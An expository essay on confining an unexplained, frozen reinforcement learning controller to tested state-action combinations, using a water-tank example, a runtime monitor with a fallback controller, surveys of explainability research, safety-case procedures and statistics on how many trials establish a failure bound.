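# Restricting an unexplained reinforcement learning controller to tested state-action combinations

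## Reinforcement learning controllers and the problem of predicting them

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements from a physical system and sends commands back to it. Engineers call this system the plant, whether it is a tank, a chiller or a reactor. A thermostat is a controller that follows a rule a person wrote, such as switching the heating on when the temperature is below 20 degrees.

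Reinforcement learning produces a controller without anyone writing the rule it follows. Engineers specify a score for good and bad results, and a program finds, by trial and error, a rule that earns a high score. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) describe the method as appealing for plants whose behaviour is hard to model explicitly, and name smart energy systems and autonomous driving as applications. The rule is usually a neural network, a long list of numbers that together turn measurements into a command. The network may control the plant very well, but nobody can tell from the numbers why it gives its commands or what it will do in circumstances it has not met.

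### The loop between controller and plant

The running example is a water tank. Water flows in at a rate the controller cannot influence and flows out through a valve it sets. The tank should neither overflow nor run dry.

At each moment the controller receives a state, a description of the plant and its surroundings. The tank's state consists of the water level, sorted into 20 bands, and the inflow, sorted into 10, so there are 20 × 10 = 200 states. The controller responds with a command, called an action, which for the tank is one of 5 valve settings from closed to fully open. A state paired with an action taken in it is a state-action combination, written (s, a), and the tank has 200 × 5 = 1,000 of them.

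The policy is the rule that maps each state to an action. Suppose the level is in band 12, the inflow is in band 4, and the policy gives valve setting 4. More water now leaves than enters, and the level sinks to band 11. The policy's output therefore helps determine its next input. A poor valve setting can put the tank in a state that it would otherwise never have reached, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one photograph does not change which photograph comes next. Because of this feedback, according to Imrie and colleagues, engineers find it hard to call a single state-action combination safe or unsafe and have to look at the sequence of steps.

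Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard formal description, a Markov decision process. It has four parts: the set of states S, the set of actions A, a reward function R that attaches a number to each combination, and a transition function p that gives, for each combination, the probabilities of the possible next states. The tank needs probabilities because the inflow can change for reasons that have nothing to do with the valve. Learning aims at a policy that maximises the expected return, the sum of rewards over time, in which later rewards usually count for somewhat less:

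$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t), \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

For the tank, the reward might be one point for every minute the level stays in the middle bands, with a hundred points off for an overflow. Because the return counts future rewards, a good policy may take actions that look wrong at the time. It may drain a half-full tank because, in training, the same pattern of level and inflow tended to come before a surge. An operator watching the valve would have trouble telling this from a fault.

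### What training leaves behind

Training starts from a network whose outputs are more or less arbitrary. The program tries actions, records the rewards, and adjusts the network's numbers so that actions with a higher return become more likely. This takes a very large number of attempts, many of them bad, so engineers usually run most of the training in a simulator, where an overflow does no damage. Imrie and colleagues therefore require that the simulator reproduce the dynamics of the real plant and adequately cover the conditions in which the plant will operate. The simulation may still differ from reality, and some projects add a round of training on the physical system to correct for this.

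A plant with 200 states hardly needs a neural network, since a table with 200 rows would hold the whole policy. Real controllers operate in far larger state spaces. Even the simple two-wheeled vehicle that Imrie and colleagues simulate has 48 range readings, with two wheel speeds to set. Dividing each reading into only ten bands gives 10<sup>48</sup> conceivable states. No table could hold that many rows, so engineers use a network that computes an action for any state, including states that never came up in training.

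With a reinforcement learning controller, engineers lose the link between what they intended and what the controller does. In conventional software, a reviewer can follow a requirement into the code and trace a failure back to a line. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for the UK's nuclear regulator, identifies the loss of this traceability as one of the main obstacles to justifying AI in safety-related systems. In reinforcement learning, the engineers' intentions enter largely through the reward function, which gives no weight to anything they leave out. For instance, a reward that depends only on the water level permits a policy that wears out the valve by driving it from one end of its range to the other every few seconds.

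Some systems keep learning after deployment. Adelard mostly leaves them out, because a safety argument would have to show that every possible future change in behaviour is safe, which is likely to be infeasible. The proposal examined here also concerns a frozen policy, which no longer learns after testing.

### Deterministic, explainable, predictable

Freezing the policy fixes its behaviour because its parameters no longer change, but we may still not know what that behaviour is. The reason is easier to see if we separate three properties that people often confuse.

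A controller is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. Adelard points out that AI components share this property with other software, but many training methods produce a policy that assigns probabilities to the actions and draws one at random. To make such a controller deterministic, engineers have to replace the draw with a fixed choice, such as the most probable action. If the policy keeps a memory of past measurements, the memory has to count as part of the input. Even with a deterministic controller, the same valve setting in the same state can lead to different next states if the inflow changes.

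ISO/IEC's international standard *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines explainability and predictability separately. A system is explainable if it can express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand, with the aim of answering the question "Why?". It is predictable if it "enables reliable assumptions by stakeholders about the output". *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page of the responsible committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, reproduces the wording.

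A person can understand exactly how a system works and still be unable to predict it. A cryptographic hash function, for example, turns any file into a short string of characters. The algorithm is fully public and always gives the same string for the same file, yet nobody can predict the string for a new file without running the algorithm. Conversely, an operator who has watched a controller for ten years may predict it very well and have no idea why it acts as it does.

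A frozen neural network can easily be deterministic without having either of the other two properties. Suppose the tank's policy gives valve setting 3 when the level is in band 11 and again when it is in band 13. If the policy were an ordinary hand-written rule, an engineer would infer setting 3 for band 12 as well, and would normally be right. Determinism does not justify that inference, because it guarantees only that the network will give the same setting for band 12 every time. Adelard describes the output of AI models as often "a poorly behaved function of the inputs", with defects that can lie far from the boundary cases on which software testers concentrate. The same irregularity makes a network sensitive to sensor noise, so a deterministic controller can look inconsistent to an operator who sees the valve keep moving while the water level is steady.

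Anyone with a copy of a frozen policy can run it to see which action it gives in a particular state. For the tank, an engineer can run it on all 200 states and print the complete policy on a sheet of paper. But this is closer to inspection than to prediction, and it can't be done for 10<sup>48</sup> states. The sheet also shows only which valve setting the policy gives, not what the water then does, which is what matters for safety. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) draws the same distinction for an agent, the field's word for a policy at work in its surroundings. It separates the agent's behaviour, meaning its actions, from its outcomes, meaning the next state, the reward and the return.

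### What explanation methods offer

If some method could explain a network well enough for people to reliably predict its actions, there would be much less reason to confine it. Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers on explaining such networks and sorted the methods by whether they explain the whole policy, a sequence of actions, or one action in one state.

To explain a whole policy, researchers often build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network. A typical surrogate is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. A trade-off between matching the network's performance and staying readable recurs throughout the survey. In one case, an agent playing a Mario game, deeper trees came closer to the network's performance but were harder to read. The tree's accuracy is also known only for states where someone has compared it with the network.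 In states unlike those, where an engineer would want to rely on the tree, it may choose a different action from the network.

To explain a single action, many methods draw a saliency map, a heat map of the parts of the input that most influenced the output. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, object that nobody can check such a map, because nobody has independent knowledge of how the network works. An explanation can then be "plausible, confident, and wrong with no way to tell". They cite a 2020 study that altered game scenes, for example by mirroring the wall of bricks in Breakout, and found that popular saliency explanations of game-playing agents often did not hold up. They rebuild the Atari console, whose every circuit is known, in a form to which explanation methods apply, so that researchers can compare the explanations with how the console actually works.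 This lets researchers test the methods, but it does not show how any particular controller's network works.

Explanations can also be judged by whether they help people predict what a controller will do, leaving aside whether they are true. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, criticize researchers for rarely doing this. Most never test their explanations on people, and those who do usually ask whether participants felt that they understood. Gyevnar and Towers propose objective tests instead. One of these, next-action prediction, measures predictability almost directly. A person is given a state s and an explanation, and tries to name π(s), the action that the policy π gives in s.

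The results so far are mixed and, on the whole, not encouraging. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to pursue four goals in the game Ms. Pac-Man, one of which was to lose a life as fast as possible. They then asked 100 participants to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. Guessing would give 25% correct answers.

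| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent acting from a similar situation in its training | 53.0% |
| Description of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence naming the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

Participants were still often highly confident, and their sense of having understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. The best method was the video, which shows what the agent did in a similar case. It is more like a test record than an explanation, because it gives no reasons for what the agent did.

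The best counter-evidence, showing that explanations can improve prediction, comes from Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*. They fitted a decision tree to an agent's recorded behaviour, took the branch that applied to the current state, and had a language model put it into plain words. Participants who read these explanations predicted the agent's next action more accurately, and found them about as helpful as explanations written by a human expert. But the gain was uneven when the language model itself predicted the next action in a simulated search-and-rescue task. Giving it the branch raised its accuracy from 65% to 95% in one set of 20 cases and lowered it from 65% to 40% in another. All the test environments were small grid worlds or simple games.

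Research on explanation methods continues. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026), for instance, extracts logical rules from trained agents and scores them with metrics that do not depend on a user's opinion. Adelard judges that an explanation is appropriate for an operator only if it is correct and understandable, and that current methods do not meet this standard. That seems right for safety purposes. An explanation that improves a person's guesses is useful for finding faults, but anyone making a safety argument would need to know in which new states the guesses fail.

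### The restricted controller

One response is to give up on foretelling what the policy does in new states, and to keep it out of them. Engineers test the frozen policy and record every state-action combination that they tried and that met the safety criterion; these combinations form the tested set, K. (What exactly a combination must go through to count as tested is a harder question than it looks.) During operation a component called the monitor checks each combination before the command reaches the plant. If the combination is in K, the policy's action goes through. If not, a fallback controller acts, which is simpler and which the engineers already trust, such as a hand-written rule. With π for the policy and β for the fallback controller, the action u that reaches the plant in state s is

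$$u(s) = \begin{cases} \pi(s) & \text{if } (s, \pi(s)) \in K,\\ \beta(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The restricted controller consists of the policy, the monitor and the fallback. The rule does not require an explanation for any of the policy's actions, but whether it makes the plant safe depends on several further assumptions.

Adelard considers much the same idea, restricting an AI system to inputs on which testers have found it to behave correctly, and notes that this would severely limit one of the key benefits of AI, its ability to extrapolate. Adelard's version refers to inputs alone, whereas K contains combinations. As long as the policy is frozen and deterministic the difference is slight, because the policy gives only one action in each state and so can produce at most 200 of the tank's 1,000 combinations. The difference matters once somebody changes the policy. Suppose the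 tests covered valve setting 4 with the level in band 12 and the inflow in band 4, and a retrained policy now gives setting 2 there. A monitor that checked only the state would let the new action through. One that checks the combination blocks it. (Adelard would go further and expect complete revalidation after any retraining.)

On an ordinary day, the tank's policy gives setting 4 in that familiar state, the monitor finds the combination in K, and the valve moves to 4. In a storm, the inflow jumps to band 10 while the level is in band 17, a state nobody tested. The policy still produces a valve setting, which may be excellent, but the monitor discards it and the fallback controller opens the valve all the way.

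## The argument for confining the controller to what was tested

In the storm, the monitor throws away a valve setting that may have been excellent. The argument for putting up with this has six premises:

1. Without an explanation of the policy, nobody can infer what it will do in untested states.
2. Tests can show that particular state-action combinations are safe.
3. The frozen policy and the plant will behave in use as they did in the tests.
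4. A monitor can recognise, during operation, whether a combination is one of those tested.
5. Wherever the monitor blocks the policy, a fallback controller can keep the plant safe.
6. What the policy may still do is useful enough to be worth the trouble.

If all six hold, engineers may use a controller that nobody can explain, as long as it acts only in tested combinations and a fallback controller acts everywhere else.

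### How the premises work together

This conclusion contains two claims, that the arrangement is safe and that it is worth having, and they need different premises. We can argue for safety one moment at a time. Suppose the water is within its limits now. If the monitor correctly finds the combination in K, the tests have shown this valve setting to be safe in this state, and because the policy and the tank behave as they did in the tests, the water stays within its limits. If the monitor does not find the combination in K, the fallback controller acts and keeps the water within its limits. Either way, the water is still within its limits at the next moment, and the same reasoning applies again. This argument does not require that anyone can explain the policy or that the restricted controller is useful.

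Engineers restrict the policy because they lack an explanation of its behaviour. If somebody found a reliable way to infer that behaviour in untested states, the restricted controller would still be safe but more restrictive than necessary. If the tested region turned out to be too small to be useful, the controller would also still be safe, but engineers would do better to install the fallback controller alone and skip the training.

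Of the four premises that safety depends on, the safe fallback is probably the most important. Whereas an unsafe combination wrongly included in K can do damage in one state, an inadequate fallback can do damage in every untested state, and these are often the difficult ones. For example, fully opening the valve will not protect the tank if a storm brings in water faster than the open valve can drain it. The assumption that the policy and the plant behave as they did in the tests is nearly as important, because a single change, such as a worn valve, can undermine the results for all combinations at once.

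The moment-by-moment reasoning also requires a strict definition of "safe". A valve setting may keep the water within its limits for now but leave the tank in a state from which neither controller can prevent an overflow. Such a setting must not count as safe.

The argument also requires all four premises to be true. If engineers were 95% sure of each, and their doubts were independent, they would be only about 81% sure that the tank is safe (0.95<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.81).

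### Earlier statements of the idea

Adelard's March 2026 study for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation comes closest to stating the proposal outright. Every AI system has an operational design domain, the range of conditions for which its developers designed it, and engineers would like a monitor that detects when conditions leave that domain. But developers often describe the domain in general terms, such as "certain lighting conditions" for an object detector, and no simple program can tell whether a photograph meets that description. Adelard therefore suggests choosing a narrower domain that a monitor can check, and mentions restricting the system to tested inputs as a further step.

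Adelard objects to the loss of extrapolation but does not estimate how much that loss would matter, which must vary greatly between applications. Extrapolation is only one benefit of a trained policy. Training may also have produced better valve settings for ordinary states than any hand-written rule would give, and the restriction does not affect those settings. Elsewhere in the study, Adelard calls optimisation tasks particularly well suited to controls that keep the AI's outputs within a region known to be safe. The objection is therefore very strong against restricting an image recogniser, which almost never receives exactly the same picture twice, but weaker for a plant that is usually in one of a small number of states.

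Adelard also supplies much of the reasoning behind the restriction, though for a different purpose. A network's defects can lie between test cases, so testers would have to try every possible input to rule them out, which is infeasible for most AI components. Adelard concludes that testing alone will very rarely justify such a component. The proposal is instead to stop the policy from acting on untested inputs.

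A similar approach exists in software security. *Test Complement Exclusion*, as described in the abstract of a talk with that title, combines two existing techniques: generating as many test runs of a program as needed to observe what it does, and sandboxing, which limits what a running program can do. The combination is meant to guarantee that behaviour which never occurred in testing will not occur in use. A program can usually stop when the sandbox refuses an operation, but water keeps flowing into a tank, so the restricted controller needs a fallback.

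Within reinforcement learning, the nearest relatives deal with learning rather than with a finished policy. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a controller to improve by trial and error without crashing a helicopter in the process. They start from a baseline controller that is safe but mediocre, store the state-action pairs that it produces, and add small random changes to its actions in the hope of finding better ones. A state s counts as known if it lies close enough to some stored state s<sub>i</sub>:

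$$\min_{i} d(s, s_i) \le \theta,$$

where d is the distance between two states and θ is a threshold that the engineers choose. In known states the controller acts on its stored cases. When it strays into an unknown state, the baseline takes over and leads it back. García and Fernández applied the method to parking a car, balancing a pole, hovering a helicopter and running a simulated business.

Like the restricted controller, García and Fernández's method draws a boundary around past experience and uses a trusted controller outside it. But its policy keeps changing, and "known" means only that the controller has been near the state before. García and Fernández assume that all the states they want to avoid are unknown, so every known state is safe. For the restricted controller, engineers would have to establish this by testing.

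*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) draws the boundary by counting. The method computes a new policy from records of an old one, and *More for Less* (2023) gives a compact definition of the combinations on which the records are too thin:

$$\mathcal{U} = \{(s,a) : \#_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a) \le N\}.$$

Here #<sub>D</sub>(s, a) is the number of times that the combination occurs in the records D. For any combination in this set, the new policy must choose the action exactly as often as the old policy did. Like K, the set is made up of combinations rather than whole states. However, "safe" has a weaker meaning here, namely that with high probability the new policy earns at most slightly less reward than the old one. If the old policy floods the tank once a month, a new one that floods it just as often can count as a safe improvement.

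The guarantee also requires a great deal of data. Suppose we want 95% confidence that the tank's new policy loses no more than a tenth of the highest possible return. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, and ignoring any improvement already estimated from the records, the formula in *More for Less* requires about 48 million recorded visits to a combination before the new policy can depart from the old one there. In practice, users of the method treat N as a setting to tune.

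So the parts of the proposal are not new. But Adelard's study and the software talk are not specifically about reinforcement learning, and neither of the two reinforcement learning methods confines a frozen policy to combinations that have passed safety tests.

### Does safety need an explanation?

Engineers can infer some things about an unexplained policy's behaviour in untested states, so the premise that nobody can is false if read strictly. Suppose they draw 3,000 states at random from the tank's operating distribution, so that each state comes up as often as it does in real use, and the policy passes every test. They can then be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand times across that distribution, which includes states they never tried. For some networks, they can also prove that the output stays within certain bounds over a whole range of states, though neither method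 explains why the policy acts as it does.

We cannot tell from a low failure rate whether the policy will fail in a particular storm, and a proof covers only the property proved. A weaker form of the premise therefore still holds, namely that test results alone do not show what the policy will do in a particular untested state. Predicting that requires a further assumption, such as that the policy's output changes only gradually between neighbouring states.

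Safety engineers disagree about whether a safety argument should require an explanation. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), the report of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, includes a contribution with the slogan "Explainability first!" The contribution bases its case on the expectations of outside assessors, who want to trace each safety requirement to the software that implements it and the tests that check it. This describes current practice accurately, but it does not show that the practice is necessary.

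Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) give a better reason in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They argue that testing alone is not enough for systems that need very high levels of confidence, and that engineers must thoroughly understand how the critical components work inside. Aviation authorities, for example, want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate that by testing alone, with 95% confidence, engineers would need about three billion hours without such a failure, which is more than 340,000 years. The remaining confidence has to come from understanding, because an engineer who knows why a mechanism works can rule out failures that no test has produced. In the 2024 version of their work, Bloomfield and Rushby asked for near-complete understanding and reported that engineers consider this infeasible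 for AI.

Explanations also help engineers find out what went wrong after a failure. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists the difficulty of diagnosing failures among the drawbacks of opacity, and the restricted controller shares this drawback. If a combination in K unexpectedly floods the tank, engineers can delete it, but without an explanation they may not know which other combinations have the same fault.

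The case against requiring an explanation starts with the poor quality of available explanations. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) grants that a precise and correct explanation would let a certification authority properly understand the system it is assessing, but notes that nobody can guarantee to produce one and that concrete methods for showing that an explanation is correct are still lacking. An authority that insisted on explanations would therefore have to reject most neural networks or accept explanations that nobody can check.

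A safety argument can be built without explaining the controller. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) sets out an assurance case that derives quantitative safety requirements for the whole system, breaks them down into requirements for the learned component, and uses dedicated models to assess the component's reliability. This provides evidence of how the component behaves, but not why. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) describes a different approach, in which designers move responsibility for safety from the learned component to other parts of the system. Similarly, Adelard thinks sufficient confidence in the AI component itself is very unlikely, so it wants the justification to concern mainly the system around it.

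Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, offer some support for both positions. They argue that what counts as acceptably safe depends on the risks and benefits and on the values of the people affected. A wrong decision need not cause harm, and people often make poor safety decisions too, so a learned controller could be an improvement even if it sometimes errs. By this standard, an unexplained controller might be acceptably safe.

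Explanation becomes important again, however, when Bragg and Habli turn to preventing accidents. They call past accidents lagging indicators, which come too late. Engineers need leading indicators, which warn that a system is drifting towards a hazard while there is still time to intervene. Bragg and Habli hold that defining leading indicators depends on being able to understand and explain the system's behaviour. They mention that the developers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, could not explain many of its moves.

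The restricted controller relies on a cruder warning sign, triggered when the policy is about to leave the tested region. People can use it without understanding the policy, but it detects unfamiliarity rather than danger. The monitor will block a good valve setting because nobody tried it, and it will give no warning when a familiar setting has become dangerous because the valve is worn. Somebody has to understand the tank to notice the worn valve.

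It seems, then, that safety requires people to understand whatever the safety argument relies on, which need not be the policy. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) complain that attention has shifted from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and they want it to shift back. The proposal fits that advice because its safety argument relies on a monitor, a fallback controller and a plant, all of which engineers can hope to understand.

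The proposal still relies partly on the policy, though. Inside the tested region the policy's commands still reach the plant, and the evidence that they are safe comes from tests. One run shows which valve setting a deterministic policy gives in a state, but the tank's response to that setting varies with the inflow. Engineers who need a failure rate of one in a billion hours therefore need the same 340,000 years of testing as before, unless the fallback controller can still prevent a failure after a bad setting. This makes the proposal much more convincing where people can accept a modest failure rate, or where the plant has independent protection, which for the tank might be an overflow pipe.

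Bragg and Habli also argue that too many safety constraints can make a system less safe, an objection that applies directly to the restriction. If the policy would have prevented a flood during the storm and the fallback controller does not, the restriction has caused the flood. The moment-by-moment reasoning rules this out only on the assumption that the fallback always works. An engineer who doubts this can't assume that blocking the policy is the cautious choice.

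### Putting the argument into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bragg and Habli sketch one for reinforcement learning. Under the main claim, that the system is acceptably safe, they place four others:

- The system is in a safe configuration.
- It can change its configuration safely as it learns.
- If it cannot do so, it can make a safe transition to a fail-safe state, with reduced functions.
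- It is safe in that state.

They leave these claims for others to support with evidence. Freezing the policy removes the need to show that it can learn safely during operation, which may well be the hardest of the four claims to support. For the restricted controller, the safe configuration is the policy operating inside the tested region, the transition is the handover to the fallback controller, and the fail-safe state is the plant running under that controller.

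Imrie and colleagues offer a procedure, AMLAS-RL, for gathering the evidence. They adapted it for reinforcement learning from AMLAS, which guides developers in assuring the safety of systems that learn from labelled examples. AMLAS-RL has six stages, and each produces part of the safety argument and the evidence for it. If a later stage shows that the controller does not meet a requirement, the developers go back to an earlier stage.

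Their example is the simulated two-wheeled vehicle with 48 range readings. It has to deliver goods to a destination without hitting an obstacle, and should spend little time in eight unsafe zones that might damage the load. In the first stage, safety scoping, the developers set three requirements:

- The vehicle reaches its destination before its energy runs out with a probability of at least 0.6.
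- It spends no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones.
- It collides with the obstacle with a probability of at most 0.1.

In the second stage, developers translate such requirements into a form that suits the learned component, but here they needed no translation because the component controls the whole vehicle. The third stage, data management, usually produces datasets, but a reinforcement learning policy generates its own data as it acts. The developers instead write plans for training and internal testing, while a separate team writes a verification plan that the developers cannot see. The fourth stage is training, followed by the internal tests. In the fifth, the verification team looks for conditions in which the policy fails. The sixth is deployment in the complete system.

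The verification team ran 500 trials with everything placed at random, and another 250 in which the vehicle started only 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's journeys, estimated its probabilities from 5,000 further trials, and used a program to calculate how often the vehicle would meet each requirement.

| | Requirement | Internal test (1,000 trials) | Random starts (500) | Starts near the obstacle (250) | Mathematical model |
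|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination in time | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average timesteps in unsafe zones | at most 20 per mission | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Collided with the obstacle | at most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

From random starts, the vehicle appears to meet all three requirements. Near the obstacle it misses two of them, and Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the third stage. Their example demonstrates the procedure, as intended, but the evidence would not satisfy a strict assessor. The vehicle succeeded in 304 of 500 trials, so its true success rate could easily be anything from 56% to 65%, and the trials do not establish that it reaches 60%. The trials near the obstacle do not establish that it falls short there, either. The requirement on unsafe zones sets a limit for each mission, but the results are averages, and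 an average of 15.5 timesteps is compatible with many missions lasting well over 20.

The restriction would change what happens after the fifth stage. Currently, the poor results near the obstacle count against the whole policy. With a restricted controller, engineers could leave the combinations near the obstacle out of K and keep the rest. Much of the proposal's appeal is that a weakness in one region would no longer disqualify a policy that does well elsewhere.

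This would take more than deleting rows from a list, however. A vehicle that starts far from the obstacle may still drive up to it, and the fallback controller then has to take over exactly where the policy struggled. If the fallback simply stops the wheels, it prevents a collision with a stationary obstacle, but the vehicle does not reach its destination. If this happened in only five of the 304 successful random trials, the success rate would drop below 60% and the vehicle would miss its first requirement. All three requirements also apply to whole missions, while K contains single state-action combinations, so somebody would have to decide what a collision at the end of a mission implies about the hundreds of steps before it.

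Imrie and colleagues suggest logging erroneous behaviour during deployment. After a crash, the team could look up the state-action pair that led to it and install a shield, which replaces the policy's action with one known to be safe. Such a shield blocks only combinations known to be bad, so it lets untested ones through, whereas the restricted controller's monitor blocks them because it allows only combinations known to be good. Engineers who chose the monitor would also need new evidence at this stage, with the policy, the monitor and the fallback controller all running together, because the earlier trials covered only the policy on its own.

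## What makes a state-action combination tested

So far, K has been the set of combinations that engineers tried and found to be safe. This definition is too vague to build a monitor from, because testers would disagree about which combinations belong in K. A usable definition must specify how often a combination must pass, whose trials count, what equipment they must use, and how long someone must watch afterwards.

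### Hard cases

Suppose testers tried the familiar combination of level band 12, inflow band 4 and valve setting 4 once, and the water stayed within its limits. One trial would be enough if the tank had no randomness, but the inflow varies, so the pass may have been luck. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) ran a small wheeled robot in a simulator 1,000 times from the same starting point with the same controller, and 44 of the runs ended in a collision. A tester who ran it only once would have had a 95.6% chance of seeing no collision, and one who ran it 30 times would still have had about a one-in-four chance of seeing none.

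Suppose that an operator set the valve to 4 in this state hundreds of times before anyone trained the policy. The setting has the same effect on the water whoever chooses it, so the operator's records are good evidence of what happens in the next minute. They are weaker evidence of what happens after that, because the policy might choose a different next setting than the operator did. The operator may also have picked setting 4 because of something that the state does not include, such as a clearing sky. In that case, the records show that setting 4 is safe when the weather is improving, but the policy will use it in any weather. An operator's records should therefore count only as evidence of an action's immediate effect, and only if the operator knew nothing relevant that the controller does not.

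If a combination passed 10,000 times in a simulator but was never tried on the real tank, the trials show only that it works in the simulator. They can count towards K only if engineers have measured the simulator's error relative to the tank and the water stayed within its limits by more than that error.

A hidden fault is harder to deal with. Suppose the valve has become partly blocked, so that setting 4 now releases only as much water as setting 2 used to. The sensors still report level band 12 and inflow band 4, the policy still gives setting 4, and the monitor still finds the combination in K. A thousand passes with a sound valve are no evidence about a blocked one, and another thousand would not help. Engineers can add a measurement that separates the two situations, such as the flow behind the valve, which makes them different states. Otherwise they have to attach a condition to the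 test results, for instance that the results hold only if somebody has inspected the valve in the past six months. (Sorting readings into bands causes a milder version of the same problem. The top and bottom of band 12 count as one state, so testers should vary the level within the band.)

Finally, a valve setting may be harmless for a second and leave the tank dry an hour later. Whether it passes depends on how long the testers watch, so the definition needs an observation period long enough for harm to develop. Some harm will go undetected however long that period is. For example, a setting that wears the valve slightly each time looks harmless in every trial, so engineers have to control the wear through maintenance.

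### The definition

Let n(s, a) be the number of valid trials of a combination, and let f(s, a) be the number of those trials in which the plant broke the safety criterion within H steps. The tested set is then

$$K = \{(s,a) : n(s,a) \ge N \ \text{ and } \ f(s,a) = 0\},$$

where engineers choose N and H in advance. A trial is valid if it meets four conditions:

- The sensor readings and the command matched (s, a).
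- The trial took place on the plant in a stated condition of repair, or in a simulator whose error engineers have measured.
- After the first action, the restricted controller ran the plant for the remaining steps.
- The trial was independent of the others.

Requiring no failures is strict, since one failure in a million trials excludes a combination. Engineers who can accept a small failure rate could instead require strong evidence that the rate is below some limit.

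The third condition is slightly circular, because the restricted controller depends on K. Engineers can start with a provisional K, run the trials, delete the combinations that failed, and repeat. After each deletion, the fallback controller acts where the policy used to, so engineers have to rerun any earlier trial that passed through the deleted combination. An operator's records can meet this condition only if H is a single step.

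The tested region consists of K and any nearby combinations that engineers can add under a stated assumption. Without such an assumption, the region is just K.

### Regions that resemble the tested region

Several other sets are easy to confuse with the tested region. For the tank, each includes something that the tested region leaves out.

| Set | What it contains | Example outside the tested region |
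|---|---|---|
| Training data | Combinations that the network met while learning | Closing the valve in band 19, which flooded the simulated tank hundreds of times |
| Operational design domain | Conditions for which developers designed the system | Inflow band 9, which the specification includes but nobody has tested |
| Safe states | States in which the water is within its limits | Level band 17 with inflow band 10, where nobody has tried the policy's valve setting |
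| Adelard's effective region | Conditions in which the supplier knows that the system works well | An untried level between two levels at which the system did well |

People probably confuse the tested region with the training data most often, because researchers frequently try to keep a controller close to its data. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, do this with a threshold on density. A combination counts as familiar if P(s, a) ≥ c, where P measures how common the combination is in the data. But they acknowledge that a learned policy may be inaccurate even on familiar combinations. They aim to keep the learned controller reliable, which they distinguish from satisfying physical safety limits. A combination may even be common in the data because early versions of the network kept making the same mistake.

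Engineers can write an operational design domain before any testing, and it usually describes conditions but not actions. The share of the domain that tests have reached is one possible measure of coverage.

Definitions of safe states also leave out actions. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), for example, defines a state s as safe if g(s) ≥ h, where g is a safety measurement and h is a threshold. Under this definition, the tank is in a safe state when nearly full, even if the policy is about to close the valve.

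The effective region comes from a diagram in Adelard's study of monitors. The diagram also shows a safe region, where the system remains safe, and an operational envelope, the conditions that engineers expect in normal use. The envelope should lie inside both regions. Because the supplier draws the effective region partly from tests, it resembles the tested region more than the others do. But "effective" means that the system does its job, not that it is safe. Adelard also warns that performance is not guaranteed everywhere in the effective region, since faults may remain between the test cases. The tested region excludes those gaps unless an explicit assumption covers them, and an assessor can challenge that assumption.

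### How many trials are enough

Suppose a combination fails with probability p in each trial. It then passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we look for the p at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

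The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for use with more than 30 patients. With a single trial, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95%, so one pass rules out only failure rates above 95%. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.3%.

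A failure rate of at most 0.3% may sound acceptable, but the tank's controller acts again and again. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps and every combination in it has passed 1,000 trials. Adding up the bounds gives

$$1{,}000 \times 0.003 = 3,$$

so the probability of a failure during the run is at most 300%, which we knew already. If we assume that the steps fail independently and multiply instead of adding, the bound is 95%, which is hardly better.

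The sum is too pessimistic, though. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several such bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the intended 5% level. Suppose the tank's policy uses 200 combinations, each with 1,000 clean trials. If every combination failed 0.3% of the time, testers would have seen about 600 failures in the 200,000 trials, but they saw none. If all 200 combinations are equally common in operation, we can pool the trials. The bound is then 3/200,000 per step, or 1.5% for the whole run.

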